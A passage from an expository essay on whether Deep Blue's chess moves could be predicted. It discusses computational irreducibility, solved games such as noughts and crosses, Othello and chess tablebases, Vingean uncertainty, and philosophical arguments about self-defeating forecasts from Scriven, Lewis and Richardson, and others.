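| Decider 2 | yes | **no** | yes |
| Decider 3 | no | yes | **yes** |

We can use the predictor to build a new decider, *g*. On question 1, *g* runs the predictor to find decider 1's answer and gives the opposite. It does the same with decider 2 on question 2, and so on, so its answers begin no, yes, no. In symbols, if *f*(*d*, *k*) is the predicted answer of decider *d* to question *k*, then *g*(*k*) = NOT *f*(*k*, *k*). Reversing an answer takes almost no time, so if the predictor stays within the limit, *g* does too, and it must have a row in the table. But *g* differs from every row in at least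 one place, so it would have to differ from itself on the question matching its own number. The predictor therefore can't exist, and any general method of prediction must sometimes take longer than the decider.

The words "general" and "sometimes" limit what this proves. It rules out a method that beats every decider on every question, but not one written to predict only Deep Blue. The result is also about the number of steps, not the time they take, so a predictor with faster hardware can take more steps and still finish first.

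Lloyd goes further than his proof when he writes that anyone who wants to know a decision in advance must put in at least as much effort as the decider. He gives a counterexample himself. For years, he and his wife went to the same restaurant in Santa Fe, where he studied the menu at length, felt he could order anything, and always ordered the half plate of chile rellenos. His wife knew what he would order from his past orders, which took her far less work than simulating his brain.

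**Chess on larger boards.** Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that perfect play in a version of chess on an *n* × *n* board, with more pieces as the board grows, takes time that increases exponentially with *n*. This is strong evidence against a simple formula for perfect chess. But the theorem is about how the time grows with board size, so it doesn't establish how long perfect play takes in ordinary chess, which has a fixed 8 × 8 board and a finite number of positions.

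The theorem also concerns perfect play, which Deep Blue did not attempt. The work needed to search to a fixed depth grows much more slowly with the size of the board than the work needed for perfect play. On an *n* × *n* board at least as large as the usual one, a side has at most *n*² pieces with fewer than 4*n* moves each, so it has fewer than 4*n*³ possible moves. Twelve plies give fewer than (4*n*³)^12 lines. Doubling the width of the board multiplies this limit by about 69 billion, which is impractical, but exponential growth is eventually faster. A proof that perfect chess is hard on large boards therefore doesn't show that the idealised Deep Blue is hard to predict.

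### Computational irreducibility

The physicist Stephen Wolfram suggested a more general reason why a shortcut might not always exist. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), he proposed that some processes are computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can find their outcome faster than by running them step by step. Krumm and Müller contrast this with the orbit of a gas planet. An astronomer can use Kepler's laws to work out where the planet will be next year without tracking its gas molecules. If the planet's motion were irreducible, the astronomer would have to follow it in nearly full detail.

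Wolfram did not give an exact definition of irreducibility. Hervé Zwirn and Jean-Paul Delahaye later proposed one, which Krumm and Müller summarise. Under this definition, a process whose result after *n* steps is *f*(*n*) is irreducible if every efficient way of computing *f*(*n*) essentially has to compute *f*(1), *f*(2) and so on up to *f*(*n* − 1) as well. Deep Blue's search looks a little like this because it went one ply deeper in each round, but that doesn't prove that every efficient method must do the same. The savings from better ordering also show that at least some of the original steps were unnecessary.

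Krumm and Müller propose a different idea, computational sourcehood. They ask whether a successful prediction, however long it takes, must contain a nearly exact image of the process it predicts. A universal computer can run any program when given a description of it. They conjecture that such a computer can reproduce the outputs of most programs only by going through the same sequence of states as the program, in some form.

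The conjecture turned out to be hard to make precise. It can't hold for every program, because some do unnecessary calculations. Krumm and Müller describe a program that calculates an enormous prime number and then stops without printing anything. A computer that detects this program can skip the calculation and stop immediately, also printing nothing.

It is also unclear what it means for one computation to contain another. The definition needs a rule for reading the original program's states off the computer supposedly simulating it. If the rule can do the whole simulation itself, the definition is empty, because even a computer that just counts 1, 2, 3 would qualify. But requiring a simple rule excludes too much. Krumm and Müller construct a computer that simulates each step but encrypts most of its working, so that no simple rule can read it. They finally suggest that similar states of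 the original should correspond to similar states of the simulation, but they could not define "similar" rigorously and left the conjecture open. The version published two years later, Krumm and Müller (2023), *Free Agency and Determinism*, has the subtitle "Is There a Sensible Definition of Computational Sourcehood?"

A proof of the conjecture would mean that predicting a typical program involves running something very like it. Deep Blue could still be predicted by running a copy. A result about most programs also would not establish that Deep Blue was one of them.

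Some authors treat difficulty of prediction as a basis for agency. The preprint *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (2025) claims to prove that autonomy requires undecidability, the property that the halting problem has. A single move made under a clock can't have this property, whoever makes it, because one of a few dozen legal moves must be made by a fixed time. Another preprint, *Substantive Agency and Computational Non-Anticipability* (2026), rejects inferring freedom from the amount of computation required: "An expensive determination is still a determination." That seems right. If Deep Blue had searched a million times as many positions, running a copy would have taken a million times as much computation, but the idealised program would have been just as deterministic.

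### Approximate predictions

A predictor who will accept less than the exact outcome can sometimes do much better. Israeli and Goldenfeld's *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* tested this on cellular automata, Wolfram's main examples. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each holding 0 or 1. At every step, each cell's new value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. The three cells have eight possible combinations of values, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each combination, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules.

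Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks and replaced each block with a single symbol, throwing away some of the detail. They then looked for a new rule that, when applied to these symbols, gave exactly the same result as running the original automaton and grouping the cells afterwards.

Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided its cells into threes and wrote 1 for a block of three 1s and 0 for any other block. The blocks then follow rule 128, under which a block is 1 at the next step only if it and both its neighbours are 1 now. A run of nine 1-blocks with 0-blocks on either side shrinks to seven, then five, three, one and none. Each change takes three steps of the original automaton. Anyone can work out the run's length by subtraction, although the individual cells still look random.

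They found a coarse description of this kind for 240 of the 256 rules. They could not say whether they failed on the other 16 for a deep reason or because they had too little computing power. The 240 include rule 110, which they count as irreducible because it can carry out any computation a computer can.

Israeli and Goldenfeld themselves call this last result trivial. Rule 110 never produces the pattern 01010, so it can occur only in the starting row. If one writes 1 for a block with this pattern and 0 for every other block, every row after the starting row is all 0s. Predicting those 0s is correct but tells one almost nothing. *Prediction* (2010), which discusses their work, overstates the result by saying that rule 110 becomes relatively simple and predictable. Israeli and Goldenfeld found other coarse descriptions of rule 110 that keep more detail, but did not show that those were easier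 to compute than the original.

The experiment still shows that an irreducible process can have some predictable features. Whether they are useful depends on what the predictor wants to know. For example, a coarse prediction for game 2 might be that White will keep the pressure on Black's weak pawns. Both Qb6 and axb5 fit that prediction, so Kasparov couldn't use it to decide which move to prepare for.

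Another chess engine gives a different kind of approximation, an exact move that may be wrong. The usual measure of accuracy is the move-match rate, the share of positions in which the predicted move is the one the player chose. Chess programmers also use this rate to look for copied code, by giving two engines the same large set of positions and counting how often they choose the same move.

Nobody can do this with Deep Blue now that IBM has decommissioned it, so a match rate would have to be calculated from the moves it played. Silver's test covers one of those moves, axb5, which all his programs chose without having Deep Blue's code or state. Two strong engines can choose the same move by different calculations if it is better than the rest, but this is little help in predicting a move when several are about equally good.

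A high match rate can also hide this weakness. Suppose that in 40 of 100 positions the choice is obvious, such as recapturing a queen, and the predictor gets all of these right. If it gets half of the other 60 right, its match rate is 70 per cent. Even with an independent 70 per cent chance of getting each move right, it would predict ten moves in a row less than 3 per cent of the time.

This result should be compared with the best achievable score, which is not always 100 per cent. If the real Deep Blue would play axb5 in 60 of 100 runs from the same position and Qb6 in the other 40, the best long-run strategy for a predictor without the timing record is to name axb5 every time, which would be right 60 per cent of the time. An exact copy of the machine, run once for each prediction with its own independent timing, would match the original only 52 per cent of the time, because both would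 play axb5 in 36 per cent of cases and Qb6 in 16 per cent.

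## Perfect or stronger play: why the result can be easier to predict than the move

Suppose Deep Blue, instead of its predictor, has the unlimited time and so plays perfectly. This makes the result easier to predict, but often not the next move.

### What Zermelo proved about chess

In 1913 the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo published a paper asking whether a chess position has an objective value that doesn't depend on vague ideas such as "the perfect player". *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory* (Schwalbe and Walker, 1997) includes an English translation of the paper and corrects several textbook accounts of it.

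Zermelo started from the fact that chess has finitely many positions, even if whose turn it is and whether each side has castled count as part of the position. He then considered all the ways the game could continue from any given position. If White can reach checkmate whatever Black does, the position is a win for White. If White can't do that but can put off defeat forever, it is a draw. If White can't do either, Black can force a win. So every position, including the starting position, has a fixed result under perfect play. Textbooks call this Zermelo's theorem, although Schwalbe and Walker credit the clear modern statement to the Hungarian mathematician László Kalmár, who published it in 1928–29.

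Zermelo cared more about how long a forced win can take. He argued that it never needs more moves than there are positions. In a longer win, some position would have to occur twice, and White could have won sooner by playing the first time as it did the second. The mathematician Dénes Kőnig pointed out a gap in this argument, which is that Black might not play the same way both times. Kalmár later proved Zermelo's claim by showing that a player who can force a win can do it without repeating a position.

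The theorem doesn't establish whether the starting position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. Zermelo left that question open, and remarked that an exact answer would stop chess from being a game.

### Working backwards through noughts and crosses

The usual way to find the value of a position is to apply minimax from the end of the game, which game theorists call backward induction. Schwalbe and Walker found that Zermelo didn't use this method, although many textbooks say he did. According to them, the first proof of this kind seems to be in John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 book.

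Takizawa (2024), in *Semi-Strongly solved*, writes the rule in a compact form. Let V(p) be the value of position p for the player whose turn it is, with +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. If the game is over, the rules give V(p). Otherwise,

V(p) = the largest value of −V(q), where q is any position that one legal move can reach.

The minus sign is there because the other player moves next, and what is good for that player is bad for this one.

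For example, number the squares of a noughts and crosses board from 1 to 9 in reading order. X has squares 1, 2 and 9, O has 4, 5 and 8, and it is X's turn.

| X's move | What follows | Result for X |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | X completes the top row | win (+1) |
| 6 | O has to take 3, and X fills 7 | draw (0) |
| 7 | O takes 6 and completes the middle row | loss (−1) |

The position is worth +1 to X, and only one move achieves it. Anyone who knows that X plays perfectly can name the move.

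Repeating this calculation back to the empty board takes little work. The game can unfold in 255,168 ways, but these pass through only 5,478 different positions, and each position needs to be evaluated only once. The empty board and the positions after each of X's nine possible first moves all have a value of 0. The full solution predicts a draw between perfect players with certainty, but it can't predict which of the nine opening moves X will choose.

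O's reply can be much easier to predict. If X starts in a corner, O has to take the centre, because every other reply loses. If X starts in the centre, O can take any of the four corners, but the four edge squares lose. So if we know that both players are perfect, we may be able to predict the second move exactly, even though we can't predict the first.

### Choosing among equally good moves

A perfect program's first move on the empty board depends on how it chooses between equally good moves. If it checks the squares in order from the top left and keeps the first best move it finds, it will take square 1, and if it keeps the last, it will take square 9. If it chooses at random, a predictor can't do better than one in nine, however much it computes, unless it has access to the source of the random choice.

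Takizawa's definition of a solution fixes a tie-breaking rule in advance, so that every position has a single designated best move. The rule affects only which of the equally good moves is designated, not the value of the position.

Which moves tie also depends on the program's goal. In Othello, where the player with more discs at the end wins, a program designed only to win will treat a win by two discs and a win by forty as equally good, while one designed to maximise its margin will prefer the larger win. Takizawa points out that the two goals in effect create different games, which may have different best moves.

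Against an opponent who makes mistakes, the rule for choosing between equally good moves can also affect the result. In noughts and crosses, seven of O's eight replies to a corner opening lose, compared with four of the eight replies to any other opening. If O picks its first reply at random and both sides then play perfectly, X wins seven times in eight after starting in a corner, but only half the time after starting elsewhere.

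*Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (2014) discusses the problem of choosing between drawing moves in a traditional board game that is a draw with perfect play. Many of the game's drawn positions are only one small mistake away from a loss for one side, so a program that treats all draws as equal will miss chances to win. Counting the moves needed to win would let it choose between two winning moves, but not between two drawing ones. Given unlimited time, Deep Blue would face the same choice in any drawn position. A predictor who knew the value of every chess position could be sure that Deep Blue wouldn't turn a draw into a loss. Whether it would beat Kasparov would depend on his mistakes and on which drawing moves it preferred.

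### How far games have been solved

Researchers distinguish several kinds of solution to a game. An ultra-weak solution gives only the result under perfect play. A weak solution also gives a strategy that achieves this result from the starting position. A strong solution gives perfect play from every position that can arise, including those that follow mistakes.

In the board game Hex, a proof shows that the first player wins with perfect play on a board of any size, but it doesn't show which moves to make. Two players take turns placing stones, each trying to connect their own two opposite sides of the board. A game can't end in a draw, and an extra stone never hurts its owner. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could place a stone anywhere and then use that strategy to win. Both players can't win, so the second player has no winning strategy and the first player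 must have one.

Solving checkers required a computer. Jonathan Schaeffer and seven colleagues weakly solved it in 2007, showing that the game is a draw with perfect play. Takizawa (2023) announced in *Othello is Solved* that Othello, a much larger game with about 10^28 positions, is also a draw.

For the proof, Takizawa listed the 2,958,551 positions that have 50 empty squares, which is ten moves into the game, counting mirror images and rotations as one position. He picked 2,587 of them and guessed a value for each, so that if every guess was right, the starting position had to be a draw. To check the guesses, he used an existing Othello program, Edax, to solve about 1.5 billion later positions with 36 empty squares. This meant searching about 1.5 × 10^18 positions in all, which would have taken Deep Blue nearly 400 years at its average speed in chess. All 2,587 guesses were right. By comparison,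 an Othello program from the 1980s could play perfectly from 14 moves before the end, according to the blog post *Othello. Solved* (2023).

Takizawa admits that he can't fully rule out hardware errors, though most of the calculations ran on machines with error-correcting memory, and anyone can repeat them with the published software. After ernest (2023) posted the result on a computer chess forum in *Othello is solved (weakly)*, another member worried that Takizawa's changes to Edax might have let it skip moves that a proof has to consider. Richard Delorme, who wrote Edax, read the modified code and approved it. His review answers the doubt about the method, but he did not repeat the whole calculation.

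Takizawa's program will never lose a game played from the starting position, so a predictor can be certain that it will at least draw. If its opponent blunders, however, the predictor can't be sure that it will choose a winning move, because a weak solution doesn't have to exploit mistakes.

In chess, researchers have strong solutions only for positions with few pieces. They build these solutions, called endgame tablebases, by working backwards. They first mark all the checkmates. Then they mark a position as won if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to one that is won for the opponent. When no more positions can be marked, the rest are draws.

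Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man completed the first free set of tables for all positions with up to seven pieces, including the kings, according to *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, an announcement on the chess site Lichess. The work for eight pieces is unfinished, but Lichess' *Op1* describes a set of tables that covers many of the eight-piece positions most likely to come up in real games. That set takes up 63 tebibytes, about 69 trillion bytes.

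De Man has written a program that could in principle produce all the eight-piece tables on ordinary hardware. Posting as syzygy in the thread *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, he said he doesn't expect anyone to finish them before the end of 2030. In May 2026, Koistinen (2026) estimated in the same thread that computing White's wins alone would take about three years, at five hours for each of 4,795 tables. De Man thought five hours was far too optimistic, though he also thought there were fewer tables.

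Discover Magazine's *Computer Scientist Solves The Game of Othello* puts the number of chess positions at roughly 10^43. That is far smaller than the 10^120 possible games that Barzangi's alien would have to run through, because many games pass through the same positions. But it is still 10^15 times the number of positions in Othello. Takizawa thinks chess might be the next famous game to be weakly solved, although this might need theoretical breakthroughs as well as faster computers.

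Nobody knows the result of perfect chess, and a program that could play it exists only as a thought experiment. But a player's results are easier to predict than its moves if it is much better than its opponent, even if it isn't perfect.

### A player stronger than the predictor

If a weak player could always predict Deep Blue's move before Deep Blue's time ran out, they could play the predicted moves against Kasparov and play exactly as well as Deep Blue. Since weak players can't play as well as Deep Blue, they can't predict all its moves.

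*Vingean uncertainty*, an article in the online mathematics and AI reference Arbital, applies the argument to Deep Blue's programmers. By building a machine that played better than they did, they gave up the ability to know its moves by intuition. They still knew that it would try to win, and had good reason to think it would often win. "Vingean uncertainty" means being unsure of a stronger player's actions but confident of their outcome. The term is named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who wanted to write about a human with artificially increased intelligence. His editor told him that neither he nor anyone else could write that story.

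Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI, developed the argument in essays from 2008. In *Belief in Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he imagines Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, Mr. G. A weak player who tries to predict either man's moves can only look for the best move, and will make the same guess for both. Yudkowsky argues that when this person calls Kasparov the better player, they mean that they expect the game to end in one of the many positions that count as a win for Kasparov. That prediction can turn out to be wrong, even though it doesn't specify any moves.

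His everyday example is a ride to the airport. A visitor to an unfamiliar city can't tell whether the friend who is driving will turn left or right at the next junction, but expects to arrive at the airport. The visitor can expect this without knowing where the trip begins, because the friend wants to get there, can plan a route and knows the city.

Readers of the essay objected that simpler things behave the same way. A ball in a pinball machine takes an unpredictable path but always ends up in the hole at the bottom. A thermostat set to 20°C keeps a room at about 20°C, although nobody knows when it will switch the heating on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room.

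The thermostat is a good objection to the idea that intelligence is needed, because it needs only a goal, a way of detecting how far off it is and enough power to correct the difference. The pinball is less similar to the chess case, as another reader explained. Someone who knows the chance that the ball will bounce left or right at each point can work out that it will reach the bottom, but knowing the chance that a weak player gives to each of Kasparov's moves isn't enough to work out that he will win.

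### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Arbital makes this last point with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. Suppose that Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and a spectator who knows nothing about chess strategy gives each of them a 5 per cent chance. RandomBlue chooses its move at random, using the spectator's probabilities. The spectator's forecast of the next move is therefore the same for both players, but the spectator expects Deep Blue to beat almost anyone and RandomBlue to lose to almost anyone.

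Someone can give a probability to every possible action and still not have stated everything they believe about what will happen. For example, a stranger watches the owner of a safe enter its three-digit code, and then watches a burglar enter three digits at random. The stranger doesn't know the code, so all 1,000 combinations seem equally likely in both cases. Yet the stranger gives the burglar one chance in 1,000 of opening the safe and expects the owner to open it, because the owner's digits will match the code, whatever it is.

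Deep Blue similarly tends to play the moves that work, whichever those are. But while the stranger lacks a fact about the lock, the chess spectator can see the whole board and knows the rules. Together these determine which moves work, but the spectator hasn't done the calculation.

More calculation would also change RandomBlue. If the spectator learns to rule out moves that lose the queen, RandomBlue will stop making them. If the spectator could predict Deep Blue's moves with certainty, RandomBlue would play exactly like Deep Blue. The difference in strength between them therefore comes entirely from what the spectator can't work out.

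### What a surprising move tells the predictor

An unexpected move from Deep Blue is usually bad news for its opponent, because Deep Blue chooses its moves for their value. According to Arbital, Deep Blue plays a move only when its search has ranked that move above all the others. If a spectator thought the move was poor, its search has probably found something the spectator missed. The same move from RandomBlue is good news for the opponent, because it was drawn at random and the spectator had good reason to think it was poor.

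Some invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose that Deep Blue could give up its queen, and that the spectator thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that this sacrifice works. If it works, Deep Blue will play it 90 per cent of the time. If it doesn't, Deep Blue will play it by mistake 0.5 per cent of the time. The chance that Deep Blue plays the sacrifice is then

0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.005 ≈ 0.05,

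or about 5 per cent. RandomBlue plays it 5 per cent of the time as well, whether it works or not.

| | Deep Blue | RandomBlue |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of playing the sacrifice | 5% | 5% |
| Chance that it works, before the move | 5% | 5% |
| Chance that it works, after the move | 90% | 5% |

The 90 per cent comes from dividing 0.045, the chance that Deep Blue plays the sacrifice and it works, by 0.05, the chance that Deep Blue plays it.

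The conclusion depends heavily on how often the machine makes mistakes. If Deep Blue would play a bad sacrifice 5 per cent of the time instead of 0.5 per cent, seeing the sacrifice would raise the chance that it works to only about 49 per cent. In the 1997 match, Kasparov was right to take the surprising move axb5 in game 2 seriously, since the programs of 2015 also chose it. But by most accounts he also took the surprising last rook move of game 1 as a sign of deep calculation, when a bug had produced it.

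### Where the argument stops working

The argument about weak players shows that nobody can name Deep Blue's moves in time without either the skill or the computing power to play them. It doesn't show that the moves are unpredictable in principle. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* says only that people who build a superhuman chess program can no longer predict its exact moves "without machine aid". A reader commented that one could work through Deep Blue's calculations on paper, and that the principle therefore has to include a time limit. This is right, but the original argument still holds, because someone who predicts Deep Blue by running a copy can also use the copy to play as well as Deep Blue.

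Someone who can predict a player's every move can play as well as that player, but the reverse isn't always true. According to Arbital, nobody can be unpredictable through superior skill in very simple games, because everyone may already know the best play. But even these games can have several equally good moves, so two people who have mastered noughts and crosses still can't tell where the other will start.

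The result is no longer easy to predict when the players are equally strong. Chess federations rate players with the Elo system, which turns a difference in rating into an expected score, counting a draw as half a point. If one player's rating is *d* points higher, that player's expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). This gives 0.99 for a lead of 800 points, 0.91 for 400, 0.76 for 200 and 0.5 for equal players.

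Deep Blue's match against Kasparov was close to this last case. The machine won two of the six games, lost one and drew three, so anyone who predicted that it would win every game would have been wrong four times. Its results were easy to predict only against ordinary players.

### Is the spectator's forecast any good?

Arbital describes the spectator's forecast of 5 per cent for each move as well calibrated. A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 5 per cent chance happen 5 per cent of the time. When there are 20 legal moves, this forecast is certain to be well calibrated, because exactly one of the 20 is played.

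When Yudkowsky first made the argument, some readers thought this was too easy. One gave the example of a coin that lands heads 99 per cent of the time. A forecaster who always gives heads and tails 50 per cent each is perfectly calibrated, because half of the outcomes given 50 per cent happen. But changing the forecast slightly, to 49.9 per cent for heads and 50.1 per cent for tails, makes the calibration terrible, because the outcomes given 49.9 per cent happen 99 per cent of the time.

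Calibration alone is therefore a poor measure of a forecast. A better measure also rewards giving a high probability to what happens. One such measure is log2(1/*p*), where *p* is the probability the forecast gave to the move played, and a lower score is better. At move 36 of game 2, Deep Blue played axb5. A forecast that gave each of White's 33 legal moves the same probability would have scored 5.0. The imaginary spectator who gave Qb6 60 per cent and axb5 30 per cent would have scored 1.7, despite favouring the wrong move.

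None of this affects the comparison between Deep Blue and RandomBlue, which requires the two forecasts to be the same, not good.

Another reader doubted that a randomised player would make dreadful moves, because a good forecaster should give practically no chance to a move the real player would never make. But a forecaster who is weak at chess often can't tell a dreadful move from a brilliant one, and has to leave some probability on both. With even a 1 per cent chance of a disastrous move on each turn, the randomised player will make at least one in about a third of 40-move games.

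### Predicting a move from the player's goals

Deep Blue's goal can also help with predicting its exact move. Dennett's method of looking for the machine's most rational move is now the best known of his three. He called it the intentional stance, because it treats the machine as if it had beliefs and desires, such as wanting to win and knowing where the pieces are. (Following the program is the design stance, and tracing the circuits is the physical stance.)

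In Yudkowsky's airport example, the prediction also starts from a goal, but it goes straight to the result. Dennett's predictor has to find the move as well, which requires recognising the best one. This is why a weak player can use the intentional stance to predict that Deep Blue will beat them and still fail to predict its moves.

The method gives an exact move when only one move serves the goal and the predictor can see which it is. If a player in check has only one legal move, the predictor doesn't even need to know the goal. More often, a player has dozens of legal moves, but all except one lose something important. If White takes a knight with a bishop and Black can safely capture the bishop in return, Black will nearly always do so. A properly composed problem that asks White to force checkmate in two moves has exactly one first move that works, so anyone who solves it can name the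 move that any perfect player with the same aim would choose.

Deep Blue searched more deeply along lines in which one side had only one good reply. An outsider has the best chance of predicting several moves in a row in these lines. If the outsider has a 95 per cent chance of predicting each of five forced replies, the chance of getting all five right is about 77 per cent. If each position instead offers three equally attractive moves, that chance falls to about 0.4 per cent.

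Komodo's line for game 2 matched Kasparov's recapture on b5, which he needed to avoid being a pawn down, but not his next move, where he had a real choice.

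## When the player can learn what has been predicted

So far, the forecast has had no effect on the player. Deep Blue would have played axb5 whether or not spectators in New York expected Qb6, because nothing they thought or said reached the machine. A forecast that does reach the player can change the move. Nobody can then correctly announce the next move of one kind of program, even with unlimited computation, and such a program may be only three lines long.

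### A program that does the opposite

Imagine a program that considers only two moves in the position from game 2, Qb6 and axb5. Before it moves, it checks whether anyone has typed in a forecast, and then follows these rules:

- If the forecast is Qb6, play axb5.
- If the forecast is axb5, play Qb6.
- If there is no forecast, play axb5.

The program is deterministic and repeatable, and its rules are simple enough for a child to follow. A predictor who writes "axb5" on a card and types nothing will always be right. But if the predictor has to type in the forecast, it will always be wrong, because the program plays whichever of its two moves wasn't forecast. A faster computer doesn't help, since it has the same two forecasts to choose from.

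The predictor also knows enough to forecast the move. Someone who types in "Qb6" knows that the program will now play axb5, and can write that on a card and seal it. *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens, 2022) describes such a predictor, which can hold the correct forecast in its memory but can't reveal it without making it false.

A contrarian player learns the forecast and then does something else. Deep Blue wasn't one, because it took no forecast as input. A forecast could still have affected it indirectly. If Kasparov had expected axb5 and used his previous move to prepare for it, Deep Blue would have faced a different position. The team could also have read forecasts in the newspapers and changed the program between games. But someone with a fast enough copy could have announced Deep Blue's next move to the whole hall, and the announcement wouldn't have changed the move.

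### Popper and MacKay

The dispute about such cases began with a slightly different question, when the philosopher of science Karl Popper asked in 1950 whether a predicting machine could predict itself. According to Rummens and Cuypers's *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (2009), two of his three arguments were that a machine can't fully describe how it describes itself, and can't hold enough information about itself. A person who tries to list everything they write has a similar problem, because each entry is another thing they have written.

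Popper's other argument relied on the logician Kurt Gödel's proof that a consistent mathematical system above a certain strength can't prove its own consistency. He argued that a computer can't predict whether it will later be able to answer a question about the consistency of its own information. Rummens and Cuypers reply that one could build a predictor that responds to every mathematical question with an error message, so its responses would be easy to foresee. They add that Popper himself seems to have admitted his case wasn't fully convincing. In any case, a limit on self-prediction doesn't prevent a second, larger machine from predicting Deep Blue.

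Starting in 1960, Donald MacKay, a British physicist who worked on the brain, wrote about predictions shown to the person they describe. Suppose a scientist examines Anna's brain, works out that she will order tea, and tells her. If Anna believes it, her brain is no longer in the state the scientist examined. She may still order tea, but the original calculation doesn't show that she will.

MacKay counted a forecast of a choice as true only if it would hold whether or not the person heard and believed it. He concluded that a choice remains "logically indeterminate" until the person makes it, even in a deterministic universe. Rummens and Cuypers find MacKay's standard highly implausible, because it implies that no statement about a future human action is true or false. A sealed note saying that Anna will order tea wouldn't count as true even if she then ordered it.

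### Scriven's "essential unpredictability"

Scriven's *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965) makes the stronger claim that there are choices nobody can predict, even if the prediction is kept secret. Before it came out, the philosopher Patrick Suppes had presented comments on the argument at a conference in May 1963, and he published them as *On an Example of Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1964).

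Scriven starts from cases in which people work out a forecast without hearing it. In one, an insurance agent refuses to cover a driver for collisions because of his terrible record. The driver realises that the agent expects another accident, takes more care and proves the agent wrong. Scriven then imagines a player who knows all the predictor's information and can work out everything that follows from it before choosing. If the information implies that the player will choose axb5, the player will find this out and choose Qb6, so the information must have been partly false. Scriven concludes that if the information was all true, it can't have implied any choice, and so the predictor couldn't have predicted the choice from it, even in secret.

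The player must also care enough about surprising the predictor. In Scriven's definition, surprise must be worth more than the difference between the best and worst options, each valued as if the predictor had foreseen it. Most players don't value surprising a spectator enough to give up a queen for it. Suppose, in hundredths of a pawn, that axb5 is worth 30 to the player, Qb6 is worth 25 and surprise is worth another 10. If the forecast is axb5, Qb6 is worth 35 and the player chooses it. If the forecast is Qb6, axb5 is worth 40 and the player chooses that, so both forecasts fail. But if surprise is worth only 2, the player prefers axb5 in both cases, so a public forecast of axb5 is correct.

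Scriven used an experiment to answer the possible objection that a player would have to do what an all-knowing predictor forecast. Someone guesses whether he will turn his head left or right and announces the guess, and Scriven turns the other way. Each guess has an even chance of being what an all-knowing predictor would have announced. After ten rounds, he has defied every guess, and the chance that none of them matched what that predictor would have announced is 1 in 1,024. This is good evidence that people can defy a forecast they have heard. Scriven's stronger claim requires that they can work out a hidden forecast, and the experiment isn't evidence of that.

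Scriven notes that even a player who always tries to defy predictions can falsify at most one fewer predictor than there are options. If one spectator announces Qb6 and another announces axb5, and those are the player's only moves, one of the spectators will be right.

### Lewis and Richardson's reply

Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, replied in 1966 that Scriven had assumed, without noticing it, that the predictor and the player can both finish their calculations. His result is interesting only if the predictor can finish, because otherwise the failure just shows that this predictor needed a bigger computer. The player, whom they call the avoider, must also be able to finish, or there is no reason to think the player will discover the forecast and avoid it.

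But how much calculation each of them needs depends on how much the other does. The predictor has to work out what the player will do, including the player's attempt to work out the forecast, and the player has to reproduce that whole calculation. Scriven assumed that some pair of amounts of calculation would let both finish against each other. Lewis and Richardson call this the Compatibility Premise and say they can find no reason to accept it.

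Suppose, to put invented numbers on it, that each side needs at least one more step than the other side has available.

| Steps the predictor can do | Steps the player can do | Who finishes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 1 million | The predictor | The forecast is right |
| 2 million | 3 million | The player | The predictor can only guess, and the player can avoid the guess |
| 3 million | 3 million | Neither | Both are guessing |

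If the predictor has *p* steps and the player has *a*, both can finish only if *p* is at least *a* + 1 and *a* is at least *p* + 1, which is impossible.

Lewis and Richardson think the assumption is easy to miss because "both can in principle do enough" has two meanings. It can mean that for any given player, some predictor could do enough calculation, and for any given predictor, some player could. That is true, but it doesn't follow that both could do enough against each other, which is the other meaning. Similarly, either of two bidders at an auction can outbid the other, but they can't both make the highest bid. So Lewis and Richardson accept that for every predictor there is a possible player it can't predict. Scriven needed the extra assumption to show that there could be a single player that no possible predictor could predict.

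They don't prove that the premise is false. They reject it because it leads to Scriven's conclusion, which won't persuade anyone who finds that conclusion plausible. If the player is deterministic, there is a more direct reason to reject the premise. Suppose both sides had complete information and finished their calculations without errors. The forecast would be right, because the predictor had calculated the move correctly, but it would also be wrong, because the player had discovered the forecast and made a different move. So at least one of them can't have finished.

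Lewis and Richardson point out that the predictor can't solve the problem by making a forecast and then reversing it because the player will do the opposite. The player is reproducing the whole calculation, including any reversals, and will avoid the final forecast.

They also consider a player who can calculate without limit and doesn't choose until the calculation is finished. No finite amount of calculation would be enough to predict this player. But if the player can be unlimited, the predictor can be too. If either stopped, the other could eventually finish, and the Compatibility Premise would be true. Without that premise, neither ever stops, and Lewis and Richardson don't accept that endless calculation is possible even in principle.

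A player on a chess clock can't do unlimited computation anyway. A contrarian program that has to move within three minutes can do only a finite amount of work, so a predictor with unlimited computation can do more. If the predictor keeps its forecast hidden, the program can defy it only by luck.

### Whether speed matters

The statistician I. J. Good discussed free will and the speed of computation in a short 1971 paper. Rummens and Cuypers group him with Lewis and Richardson as people who thought the outcome depends on how fast the two sides can calculate. They describe a race, won by the faster side, in which the predictor makes a secret forecast, the player works it out and changes its planned move, the predictor makes a new forecast to allow for this, and so on until the moment of the move.

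Rummens and Cuypers avoid this race by requiring the predictor to produce and reveal the forecast at a fixed time before the move. The player then only has to read the forecast and do the opposite. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with a red light and a green light. The box flashes red when someone enters the forecast "green" and green when the forecast is "red". Even with unlimited time and computing power, a predictor could not give the box a correct forecast, because the forecast goes in before the light comes on and determines its color.

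This objection is right about announced forecasts, but Lewis and Richardson were writing mainly about hidden forecasts, which the player has to reconstruct. For those, the amount of calculation on each side does matter.

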